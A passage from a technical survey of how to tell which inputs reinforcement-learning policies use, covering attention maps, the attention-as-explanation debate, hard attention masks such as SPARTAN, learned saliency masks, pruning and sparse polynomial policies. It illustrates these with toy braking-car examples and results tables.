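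In Ms. Pac-Man, the blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* produced a map for the policy that lined up with one of the four attention maps. Its map for the value estimate lined up with another, which followed possible routes further ahead. The maps were compared by eye, but the blurring method doesn't depend on the attention weights.

As another, numerical check, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero in four games and rescaled the rest. The scores stayed broadly the same, so these agents could play without the information from the low-weight areas.

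They also pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest at a place and time where no fish had appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish survived because it existed only in the picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responded to the fish itself instead of following a memorised routine.

A bright grid position still doesn't show which pixels mattered, because the earlier layers combine neighbouring pixels and previous frames. Pham and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that these layers usually process overlapping windows of the image, so one object can contribute to several grid positions, and a map stretched back over the image is displaced from the objects it should mark. Their network computes attention from windows that don't overlap and uses overlapping windows only in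 later layers.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added an attention module to a standard Atari network. The attention weights don't add up to 1, because normalising them lowered the game scores. One version played about as well as the original network but produced coarse maps. Another produced sharp maps but played worse, averaging 866 points in the shooting game Beam Rider compared with 6,949 for the original.

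The paper scored the maps by how well they matched the eye movements of people playing the same games, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. No network was clearly the best. The paper reports that all of them beat chance, but its figures show that the version with sharp maps fell below chance on one measure in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. It also infers from bright tunnels in the Breakout maps that the agent considers shooting through them a good strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found this kind of claim to be untested.

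### An agent that receives only ten patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, went further and discarded most of the image. Their program cuts a 96 × 96 picture into 529 overlapping patches and computes a 529 × 529 table of attention weights. Tang and colleagues describe each row, which adds up to 1, as one vote that a patch divides among all the patches. The program adds up the votes for each patch and keeps the ten patches with the most. A small controller chooses the action using only the positions of those ten patches, which are 20 numbers in total.

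Picking a top ten has no useful gradient, so they trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the network and favours the better ones. The agent has only 3,667 adjustable numbers. It averaged 914 points in a car-racing game, above the 900 needed to count as solving it, and kept most of its score when the game looked different:

| Change to the racing game | Ten-patch agent | PPO agent |
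|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 865 |
| Different colours | 866 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 855 |

Here the map has a clearer meaning than in the other agents, because the controller receives nothing about the 519 unmarked patches. However, all 529 patches help determine which ten are selected, so a change to an unmarked patch can alter the selection and therefore the action.

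The marked patches can also leave out something the policy depends on. When Tang and colleagues replaced the background with random noise and trained a new agent, the agent marked only noise and never the road, yet it averaged 577 points. It has to track the road somehow to score at all, presumably from where the noise is missing, but a reader of the map would conclude that it ignores the road.

### The case against attention as explanation

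*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights on language tasks such as classifying film reviews. In the main model, a recurrent network read each text in both directions and produced one token per word. An attention layer then averaged the tokens.

If attention weights measured importance, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as gradients and removal scores do. Jain and Wallace measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, it was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with removal. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the agreement with gradients was about 0.65. They attribute the difference to the recurrent network, which mixes information between words, so the weight on one word is partly a weight on its neighbours.

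They also changed the attention weights while keeping the tokens fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words almost determine the diagnosis. Moving weight away from those words changed positive predictions.

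### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but the search picked new weights separately for each review, with no evidence that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid even if others exist.

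Policy B, which brakes if the obstacle is near or the light is on, supports this last point. Suppose that in the near state the tokens for distance and light both have a value of 10, which means "brake". Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 10, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The output stays the same because either input is enough. Alternative weights therefore don't prove that the originals were wrong, but they do show that a high weight is no evidence that the car needs that input.

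Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. First, they forced all the weights to be equal. This barely lowered accuracy on two news-classification tasks, so the attention layer contributed little there and its weights were a poor test of either position. Next, they trained the same network from eight random starts to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less surprising.

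In another test, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, the weights should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The adversarial weights come from their fourth test, in which they trained a complete network to copy the original network's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's.

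| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three tasks and practically tied on the fourth, so they are far from arbitrary. This shows that the weights mark words useful for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words.

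The adversarial networks also matched the originals' accuracy. On full film reviews, one scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, although their attention differed considerably. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one faithful account of a prediction. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations. (The adversarial result isn't conclusive either. Two networks with the same predictions may really use different words, as policies A and B use different inputs.)

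Later work has not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and that the part of the attention table that affects the output does help explain a language model's predictions. Applying their argument requires separating that part from the rest, so it doesn't justify treating the raw weights as a measure of importance.

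The weak correlations of attention weights with gradients and removal scores are the most relevant evidence about what a policy uses, since both sides accept them. But they come from text classifiers, and gradients and removal scores are imperfect measures of importance themselves.

### Small weights and mixed tokens

Softmax weights are never exactly zero in theory, because an exponential is always positive, and many small weights can add up. If one of 540 grid positions has a weight of 0.5, the others have an average weight of about 0.0009. The map would look like one bright spot on a black background, but half of the total weight would lie in the black area. Mott and colleagues' cut-off test suggests that this was not a problem in the four games they tried, but it has to be checked for each agent.

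Stacking several layers causes a further difficulty. After one layer of self-attention, the token for the light may contain information about the distance, so a second-layer weight on the light's token is not simply a weight on the light. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose attention rollout, which follows information through all the layers. (A transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers.) The version in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) replaces each layer's table of weights A with

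Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the content that each token carries forward unchanged. Multiplying the tables for all the layers adds up the contributions of every route from an input to an output. If token 2 gives token 3 a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, and token 1 gives token 2 a weight of 0.8 in the second, that route contributes 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 to the influence of input 3 on output 1. Rollout agreed better than raw weights with removal scores and gradients, but it still ignores the values.

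Making the weights sparse, so that many are exactly zero, does not solve the mixing problem. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three text-classification tasks. They found only a weak relationship between a word and the model's internal vector at the same position, and could not trace sparse weights back to a small set of influential words. A method that limits which inputs matter has to account for the routes inputs can take through every layer.

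### Hard masks and the path matrix

SPARTAN (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) is a transformer that does this. It is a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment instead of choosing actions. Its tokens represent objects, and the aim is to learn which objects affect which others at each moment.

Lei and colleagues explain why thresholding ordinary attention weights is not reliable enough. Suppose only one object affects the ball. A network can predict the ball's movement as long as that object has some weight, because later layers can amplify it. That weight need not be the largest, so a threshold may remove the real cause and keep an irrelevant object.

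SPARTAN instead makes each connection between tokens either open or closed. For tokens i and j, it samples a mask Mᵢⱼ that is 1 (open) with probability sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ) and 0 (closed) otherwise. When the connection is closed, token i receives nothing directly from token j. The mask depends on the tokens, so it can change from one state to the next. The sampled mask has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to it.

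To count the routes through L layers, Lei and colleagues multiply the masks into a path matrix:

P = (M_L + I) … (M₂ + I)(M₁ + I)

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the number of open routes from input j to output i. Adding I accounts for the content that each token carries forward.

Suppose a braking car's policy has three inputs (distance, light and speed) and two attention layers. In the first layer, the distance token receives from the light token, and the light token receives from the speed token. In the second layer, the only open connection is from light to distance. Each group of three numbers in the table lists what a token receives from distance, light and speed, in that order.

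| Receiving token | M₁ + I | M₂ + I | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Light | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Speed | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The number of routes from speed to the distance token is the product of the distance row of M₂ + I and the speed column of M₁ + I, which is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Speed reaches the light token in the first layer and, through it, the distance token in the second, although neither layer connects speed to distance directly. The light has two routes, since it can cross to the distance token in either layer.

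The number of routes doesn't measure how strong their influence is. The light has twice as many routes as distance itself, but the values on those routes could be tiny. A count of zero is more informative. If the second-layer connection from light to distance were closed, the top row of P would be 1, 1, 0, and no change to the speed could affect the output of the distance token while the switches were held in place.

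The condition about the switches matters because changing an input can also change which connections are open. Suppose a network implements policy B by opening the light's connection only when the light is on. When the obstacle is far and the light is off, the light has no open route, but turning it on would open one and make the car brake. The path matrix describes only the routes in use in one state, so it can miss an input whose current value keeps its own route closed.

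Training reduces the expected total of P as far as possible without making SPARTAN predict worse than a fully connected network. Lei and colleagues compared the open routes with the true causes in two simulations where they knew which objects affected which. In a version of Pong, SPARTAN's graph of causes differed from the true one by 1.51 connections on average, compared with 6.37 for an ordinary transformer. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the figures were 1.17 and 6.29. SPARTAN also predicted slightly better in both. The ordinary transformer had an advantage in the graph comparison, because its attention threshold was chosen to fit the true graph as closely as possible.

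The SPARTAN paper then removes objects that had no effect on the prediction. The ordinary transformer's error changed by 1,140% on average in Pong and 138% in the physics simulation, while SPARTAN was much more robust. This supports the claim that closed routes reflect what the model ignores. As with the rebuilt Atari console, though, the known answers describe the simulated world, so they can't be used to check a policy.

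*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses SPARTAN to recover hidden properties of a physical system, such as the masses of colliding objects, from recorded movements. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the technique has also been adapted to make the attention of an already trained language model sparse. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a sparse language model links "large" to its opposite, "small". Five attention components carried 80% of the measured influence between the two words, while the same analysis of the dense model produced a much more complicated circuit.

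### Sparse attention in a policy

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, applied hard masks to reinforcement learning. They call a policy sparse-dependent if a small subset of the state variables is enough to determine the next action:

π(s) = π(φ(s))

where φ(s) is the subset, which can change from state to state. In Procgen's dodgeball game, the player has to dodge balls and mostly needs to know what is nearby. In its maze game, the right move can depend on almost the whole picture.

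The new method is meant to help policies cope with unfamiliar levels by removing information they don't need. Earlier methods multiplied the pixels by a learned mask, but the network that computed the mask used the whole image and could fail on a new level. In the new method's first attention layer, each switch depends on only two tokens, and the switches in later layers depend on tokens that the earlier masks have restricted.

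The network first turns the image into a grid of tokens with ordinary convolutional layers and adds each token's position. It then applies masked attention layers, and a final masked layer combines the tokens into one output that determines the action. The switches have their own queries and keys, separate from those that set the attention weights. If R is the number of open routes from all the inputs to the final output, and μ is the number when every connection is open, the extra loss is

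loss = E[(α − R/μ)²]

Here α is the target fraction of open routes, which Horsch and colleagues set to 0.05. Unlike SPARTAN's penalty, this loss also rises if too few routes are open.

In the three-input example, suppose the final layer reads only the distance token. The inputs then have 1, 2 and 1 routes, so R = 4. With every connection open, each input would have 16 routes, so μ = 48 and R/μ is about 0.083. That is above the target, so the loss would push the network to close connections.

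In this calculation, all three inputs can affect the output even though only 8% of the routes are open. With 64 inputs and the same layers, μ would be 270,400, and keeping 5% of those routes open would leave an average of 211 per input. The loss therefore encourages the network to use fewer inputs but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Results on Procgen

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games for 25 million steps, then tested them on 100 other levels. They repeated this with 10 random seeds. The table gives average returns for dense attention and for sparse attention with the 5% target.

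| Game | Training levels, dense | Training levels, sparse | Unseen levels, dense | Unseen levels, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 13.24 | 3.85 | 10.95 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 9.77 | 4.88 | 5.41 |
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 26.51 | 11.32 | 21.61 |
| Chaser | 3.19 | 9.33 | 2.71 | 8.73 |
| Starpilot | 37.27 | 48.61 | 36.69 | 46.38 |
| Heist | 6.46 | 8.36 | 2.62 | 4.12 |
| Climber | 7.69 | 9.19 | 5.71 | 6.76 |
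| Fruitbot | 31.45 | 32.49 | 30.07 | 30.74 |
| Leaper | 9.74 | 9.75 | 8.88 | 9.11 |
| Coinrun | 9.68 | 9.51 | 8.42 | 8.84 |

On unseen levels, sparse attention almost tripled the return in dodgeball, from 3.85 to 10.95. In maze, the return rose only from 4.88 to 5.41, with standard errors of 0.29 and 0.18, so the gain could be chance. Horsch and colleagues had predicted this contrast, because a maze has little information to remove.

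Sparse agents also did better on the training levels in nine of the ten games, so the masks seem to have helped the agents learn as well as generalise. In maze, the sparse agents scored 9.77 on training levels but only 5.41 on new ones, a much larger drop than for the dense agents. In dodgeball, though, they kept 83% of their training return on new levels, compared with 72% for the dense agents.

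Dense attention was also a weak baseline in some games. On the training mazes, a plain convolutional network without attention scored 9.26, compared with 5.78 for dense attention. Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning each method separately could narrow the gaps. However, the convolutional network scored only 2.19 on unseen dodgeball levels, so the gain in that game is not due only to the weak baseline.

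They also varied the target fraction. In dodgeball, every target they tried improved results on unseen levels. In maze, sparsity made much less difference. A wide range of targets worked in most games, but nobody has a method for finding the best target.

### What the importance maps marked

Horsch and colleagues mapped the total attention each area of the screen received. On a dodgeball level from training, the dense agent's map highlighted the player, the enemies and parts of the level's structure. The map for an agent with a pixel mask highlighted the area around the player and some of the structure. The sparse agent's map highlighted only the player's surroundings.

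On an unseen dodgeball level, the dense agent's map again marked the player and several enemies. The pixel-mask agent's map included areas with no apparent relevance, which Horsch and colleagues interpret as the mask failing to generalise. The sparse agent's map marked the areas the player was facing. The paper shows the same comparison of the three agents for maze but does not discuss what the maps mark.

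The researchers inspected these maps by eye, as single examples, and did not score any of them for faithfulness. They call the sparse map better because it marks what a player ought to need on a new level, which is a judgement of plausibility. The maps also show attention rather than open routes, so a bright area may have little effect on the action. Because the tokens come from convolutional layers, the token for an area can also contain information from the surrounding pixels.

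The masks would allow a stricter test. If a distant enemy has no open route to the output, moving it should not change the action unless the move opens a connection. An experimenter could move such enemies in many states and count how often the action changes, using the same random draws for the switches before and after each move.

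## Explanations and policies limited to few inputs

In work on input importance, "sparse" can describe an explanation or a policy, and a heatmap with one bright spot could come from either. A sparse explanation shows only a few of the policy's inputs but doesn't change the policy, so the inputs it leaves out may still affect the action. A sparse policy can use only a few inputs, which Horsch and colleagues tried to achieve with masked attention.

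### Sufficient sets and necessary inputs

A set of inputs is sufficient in a given state if their current values determine the action, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is necessary in that state if changing it alone can change the action. Every sufficient set contains every necessary input, because changing an input outside a sufficient set cannot change the action.

| State | Policy A: smallest sufficient set | Policy A: necessary | Policy B: smallest sufficient set | Policy B: necessary |
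|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle near, light on | distance | distance | distance alone or light alone | neither |
| Obstacle far, light off | distance | distance | distance and light together | both |

In the near state, a sparse explanation of policy B could correctly show that the distance is enough to make the car brake. But a reader who concluded that only the distance matters would not expect the car to brake when a faulty light comes on.

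"Whatever values the other inputs take" includes combinations that never occur in driving. If we counted only the combinations that do occur, as conditional sampling does, the light would be sufficient for policy A too.

Nobody can try every combination of thousands of pixels, so researchers hide some pixels by replacing them with a fixed value and look for a small visible set that leaves the policy's action unchanged.

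### Learning a mask for a frozen policy

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to draw the mask while keeping the policy's weights fixed. The mask m(s) gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the pixel's brightness. Training used 50,000 recorded states and this loss:

loss = Σ ½‖π(m(s) ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m(s)‖₁

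Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and ‖m(s)‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term is small if the policy acts the same way on the masked picture, and the second is small if the mask lets little of the picture through. The number α sets the penalty for keeping a pixel.

Multiplying a pixel by zero turns it black, which hides nothing if the pixel is already black. An important feature in the game Tennis is black, so Shi and colleagues brightened every pixel slightly.

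Raising α narrows the mask, and the order in which features drop out ranks them by importance. In Duckietown, a driving simulator where the car must stay in its lane, distant lane markings dropped out before nearby ones, and the outer edges of the lines before the inner edges.

This ranking can mislead when inputs are redundant. Suppose hiding the distance sets it to 10 and hiding the light sets it to "off". With those values, the smooth version of policy B brakes with probability 0.5. The table shows the loss for the near state, using the braking probability as the policy's output.

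| Inputs shown | Braking probability | Loss | Braking probability if only the other inputs are shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Distance | 1 | α | 1 |
| Light | 1 | α | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2α | 0.5 |

For any α between 0 and 0.125, showing only the distance is as good as showing only the light, and either is better than showing both. One training run could therefore mark the distance and another the light. The ranking would put the unmarked input last, although the two are interchangeable in this state.

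The Duckietown car earned more reward with the mask than without it on nine of ten maps. Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep the relevant information and filter out the rest. But if the gains are real, the masks changed how the car drove, so some of the hidden pixels must have affected the original policy's actions.

In another test, new policies were trained on only the pixels kept by a mask. In the racing game Enduro, these policies scored 2,755 with the learned masks, 1,741 with masks from the blurring method and 820 with masks from gradients. The methods ranked in the same order in Seaquest and Space Invaders. As with other retraining tests, this shows that the learned masks kept information useful for the task, but not that the original policy used it.

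Shi and colleagues also used the masks to explain one kind of failure, in which the car got stuck at a left turn beside grass and a lake, neither of which had appeared in training. The mask drifted from the white edge line to the scenery, and they attribute the failure to the agent's shifting attention. However, the scenery was new to the mask network too, so part of the drift could be an error in the explanation.

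### Checking what the mask leaves out

VisionMask, the method of Zuo and colleagues, also checks the pixels outside the mask. It trains a network to draw one map per action, again with the policy fixed. The loss has three parts:

- The action part rewards a map for the chosen action that leads the policy to that action, and maps for the other actions that don't.
- The remainder part rewards maps whose unmarked pixels, shown alone, leave all actions equally likely.
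- The area part pushes the average map value towards a chosen target.

In the last column of the table above, the braking probability is 0.5 only when the explanation shows both inputs. The remainder part would therefore favour marking both the distance and the light, whereas the loss of Shi and colleagues favours marking only one. The two marked inputs would be necessary as a group, though neither is necessary by itself.

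This assumes that a policy without useful information has no preference between actions. If hidden inputs took their far-state values instead, policy B would drive on when both were hidden, and no mask could make the two actions equally likely.

The next table compares VisionMask with LIME and with Explainer, an earlier method that learns masks for image classifiers. "Action kept" is the share of states in which the policy chooses the same action from the masked picture as from the original. Sparseness is 0% if all pixels are equally important and approaches 100% if all the importance is in a few pixels.

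| Environment | Action kept: VisionMask | Explainer | LIME | Sparseness: VisionMask | Explainer | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9% | 92.2% | 78.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 98.3% |
| Enduro | 98.7% | 90.2% | 88.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 90.2% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 90.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 97.6% | 84.5% | 89.5% | 81.2% | 96.6% |
| VizDoom | 87.8% | 84.2% | 72.1% | 47.8% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
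| Highway driving | 98.1% | 95.0% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 80.5% |

VisionMask outperformed Explainer, usually with maps that were about as sparse or sparser, but in VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game, its maps were much less sparse. LIME had the sparsest maps in five environments but preserved the agent's action less often.

A map's sparseness depends partly on the target area. In Super Mario Bros., raising the target from 10% to 40% of the picture lowered sparseness from 79.0% to 48.1%, but the policy kept its action in about 96% of states at either setting. Because small and large maps can preserve the action equally well, a small map doesn't show that the policy uses few pixels.

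The remainder part of the loss made little measurable difference. In Super Mario Bros., adding it to the action part changed the insertion score from 56.7 to 56.5 and the deletion score from 23.7 to 23.8. Adding the area part then improved both scores, raising insertion to 67.6 and lowering deletion to 20.4.

Zuo and colleagues also used the maps to choose which objects to remove. In one state, Mario moved left and the map marked a piranha plant. When they removed the plant from the image, Mario jumped right instead. This is more direct evidence that the plant was necessary for the move left, although it comes from a single example.

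### Pruning inputs out of a policy

A policy cannot respond to an input that has no connections to the rest of the network. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such policies by repeating three steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Remove the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero, counting all layers together.
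3. Reset the surviving weights to their values before training.

After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain, and some inputs may have lost all their connections.

In Cart-Pole, pruning left only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and removed the cart's position and velocity. Vischer and colleagues explain that the laws of motion are the same for a cart at rest and a cart moving at constant speed. (In the standard version of the task, an episode also ends if the cart leaves its track, so position can matter in principle. The agents presumably balanced the pole without drifting that far.)

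In Acrobot, the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum. Pruning removed every input that described the links' angles and kept only their two angular velocities. New, unpruned networks trained on only the remaining inputs also learned both tasks, which confirms that those inputs are enough.

Some simulated robots needed a larger share of their inputs. The two-legged Walker2D reached full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, while the four-legged Ant needed 22 of 28.

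Pruning also removed parts of image inputs. In a maze with patrolling enemies, it removed the inputs for enemies at locations that enemies could never reach. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, it removed information about enemy bullets more than one step away from the player, since the player can still dodge at the last moment.

Which inputs disappear also depends on the size of the weights before training. Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, gives a layer with n inputs random weights with a standard deviation proportional to √(2/n). For a network with 4 inputs and 64 units in each hidden layer, √(2/n) is 0.71 in the first layer and 0.18 in the next. Because the program compares weights across all layers, it tends to remove fewer from the first layer, so irrelevant inputs remain for longer. In a network with thousands of pixels as inputs, the first layer starts with very small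 weights and loses them quickly.

Vischer and colleagues found that dividing the first layer's initial weights by ten made pruning identify the irrelevant control variables reliably within a few rounds. Smaller divisors separated the variables more slowly, and larger ones removed too much of the first layer. Xavier initialisation, another scheme, also takes the number of outputs into account. It gives 0.17 and 0.13 in the same example, which makes the layers more comparable.

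Like retraining, pruning tests what the task requires rather than what the original policy used. If pruning removed distance from the braking car's inputs, the result would be policy D, which brakes based on the light alone.

### Copying a policy with a gradient penalty

Blurring tends to give cleaner maps than gradients do, but it takes much longer. For a simulated car that received a new picture every 0.05 seconds, a gradient map took 0.002 seconds to compute and a blur map took 0.97 seconds, during which about 19 more pictures arrived.

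Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, tried to get clean maps at the speed of gradients by changing the policy. Their method, DIGR, first computes blur maps of a trained policy for a sample of states. It then trains a new network to copy the policy, with a penalty on the gradient wherever the blur map is dark:

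loss = E[(1/N) Σᵢ 1(Pᵢ ≤ λ) × Gᵢ] + α E[KL(π_old ‖ π_new)]

For input i, Pᵢ is the old policy's blur saliency and Gᵢ is the new policy's gradient saliency, with each map scaled so that its maximum is 1. The factor 1(Pᵢ ≤ λ) is 1 if Pᵢ is at most λ and 0 otherwise. The experiments set λ to 0.1. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old policy's.

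Xing and colleagues scored the maps in Red-Fetch-Green, where a red agent has to pick up a green object and ignore a yellow and a blue one. They counted the agent and the green object as important, and empty squares as unimportant. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a map separates the two, with a maximum of 1.

| Map | Important saliency | Unimportant saliency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
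| Plain gradient, original policy | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation, original policy | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Blurring, original policy | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| SARFA, original policy | 58.40 | 42.17 | 0.895 |
| Plain gradient, DIGR copy | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The copy's maps were the cleanest, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, reached almost the same AUC without requiring a new policy. The scores measure the maps against what the task should require, not against what the policies used. They exclude the walls and the two distracting objects, whose influence Xing and colleagues considered uncertain.

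The copy's behaviour suggests that it did become less sensitive to small changes in the picture. It withstood four kinds of adversarial attack, which make such changes to mislead the policy, much better than the original did. Copying without the gradient penalty helped only a little.

However, a policy can still use an input for which its gradient is tiny, as the smooth policy B does with the light in the far state. DIGR therefore encourages a policy to respond less to some inputs but doesn't prevent it from using them. Its maps also explain the copy, so they apply to the deployed policy only if the copy is the one deployed.

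### Hiding distractions during training

Other methods learn what to hide while the policy is learning its task. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value in a given state without changing an optimal policy's action probabilities or the value of any action. They infer that masking such pixels is safe. This holds for one pixel at a time, but not always for several. Changing any one pixel of a large ball might make no difference, so every pixel of the ball could count as a distraction, but masking them all would hide the ball.

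MaDi places a small network in front of the policy and the value function. This network produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and adds only 0.2% to the number of weights. It learns from the error in the value estimates, which rises if the mask hides something important. The loss contains no penalty for keeping pixels.

During training, the program blends each stored picture equally with a random photograph, so the same game state appears with many different backgrounds. This creates an incentive to hide the background, because darkening it makes these pictures more alike and the value easier to estimate.

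Grooten and colleagues trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, then tested them with videos playing in the background and the ground removed. Adding the mask barely helped SAC, raising its average return from 175 to 183. The mask helped SVEA, which trains on the blended pictures and so sees varied backgrounds, much more, raising its average return from 481 to 664.

Another test used a real robot arm that had to bring its camera close to a red circle on a screen. With videos playing behind the circle, the average reward near the end of each attempt was 0.74 with MaDi, 0.47 with SVEA and 0.32 with SAC. MaDi scored 1.95 on the plain screen used in training, so the videos still reduced its performance considerably.

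MaDi's masks only dim pixels, and a hidden pixel can still influence which others the mask lets through, as with the ten-patch agent. A dark area in the mask is therefore weaker evidence that the policy ignores an input than a pruned connection is.

Saliency maps can also guide the training directly. The method SGQN, from Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, keeps only the pixels with the highest gradient saliency and penalises any difference this makes to the value estimate:

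consistency loss = E[(q(s, a) − q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

Here M is 1 for the most salient pixels and 0 for the rest. SGQN also trains the network to predict M from a picture blended with a random photograph, to encourage it to recognise the same important pixels against any background. The table gives average returns over five tasks, all learned with plain backgrounds.

| Training method | Plain background | Video background | Video background, no ground |
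|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the hardest test, the two losses together worked far better than either alone. Grooten and colleagues got weaker results when they ran SGQN themselves. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, SGQN scored 592 with a video background, compared with 956 in the original paper. They describe the method as sensitive to the share of pixels it keeps.

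The trained SGQN policy receives the whole picture, so it can still use the background. Bertoin and colleagues also point out that the method assumes the early saliency maps are reasonably good. If an early map of the braking car marked the light instead of the obstacle, the consistency loss would strengthen the policy's dependence on the light.

### Policies short enough to read as formulas

A policy with few enough terms needs no separate explanation, because people can read it directly. *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) replaces the policy's neural network with a polynomial trained to use few terms. The value function remains a neural network.

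The L0 norm is the number of nonzero coefficients. It has no useful gradient, because it jumps by 1 whenever a coefficient reaches or leaves zero. Botteghi and Fasel therefore multiply each coefficient by a random gate that can be exactly zero, and penalise the probability that the gate is nonzero. This probability changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient methods can reduce it. After training, each gate takes a fixed value, and the terms whose gates are zero disappear.

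They tested the method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes instabilities in flame fronts and fluids. The policy has to calm the system using eight sensors and eight actuators. Its nine inputs are the sensor readings m₁ to m₈ and a physical parameter μ between −0.25 and 0.25. Polynomials up to degree three in nine variables have 220 possible terms, which makes 1,760 coefficients for the eight actuators. The learned rule for the fourth actuator kept only six terms:

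a₄ = tanh(−7.524m₄ + 0.226m₃² − 2.128m₃m₇ − 2.659m₈μ − 0.691m₁μ² − 0.317μ³)

Sensors 2, 5 and 6 do not appear in the formula, so they cannot affect this actuator. The largest coefficient belongs to the actuator's own sensor, m₄, and makes the actuator push against that sensor's reading. The formula also shows when an input matters. For example, sensors 1 and 8 have no effect if μ is 0.

The term with m₁ is weak evidence that good control needs information from distant sensors, though Botteghi and Fasel take it as a sign of this. Since μ² is at most 0.0625, the effective coefficient of m₁ never exceeds 0.043 in size, about 170 times smaller than that of m₄. The term with m₃m₇ is better evidence, but it also becomes small as the readings approach the target of zero.

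The sparse polynomials earned higher rewards than neural-network policies, both during training and when tested on new values of μ. They also did better when the researchers added noise to the sensors. The results come from four training runs per method. A similar comparison on a second equation gave the same ranking.

This approach becomes impractical with many inputs. The four-legged robot's 64 feedback numbers, for example, would produce 47,905 possible terms per action. Botteghi and Fasel suggest compressing large inputs first, but the formula would then use compressed numbers that may mean nothing to a reader.

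*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with four others, including the sparse polynomial. The table gives average training rewards with standard deviations over five runs, and values closer to zero are better. The second task is steering a particle through a swirling flow. TD3, the standard algorithm on which the polynomial method is based, uses a neural network as its policy.

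| Method | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Swirling flow |
|---|---|---|
| HypEMBER | −82.9 ± 8.4 | −28.6 ± 5.5 |
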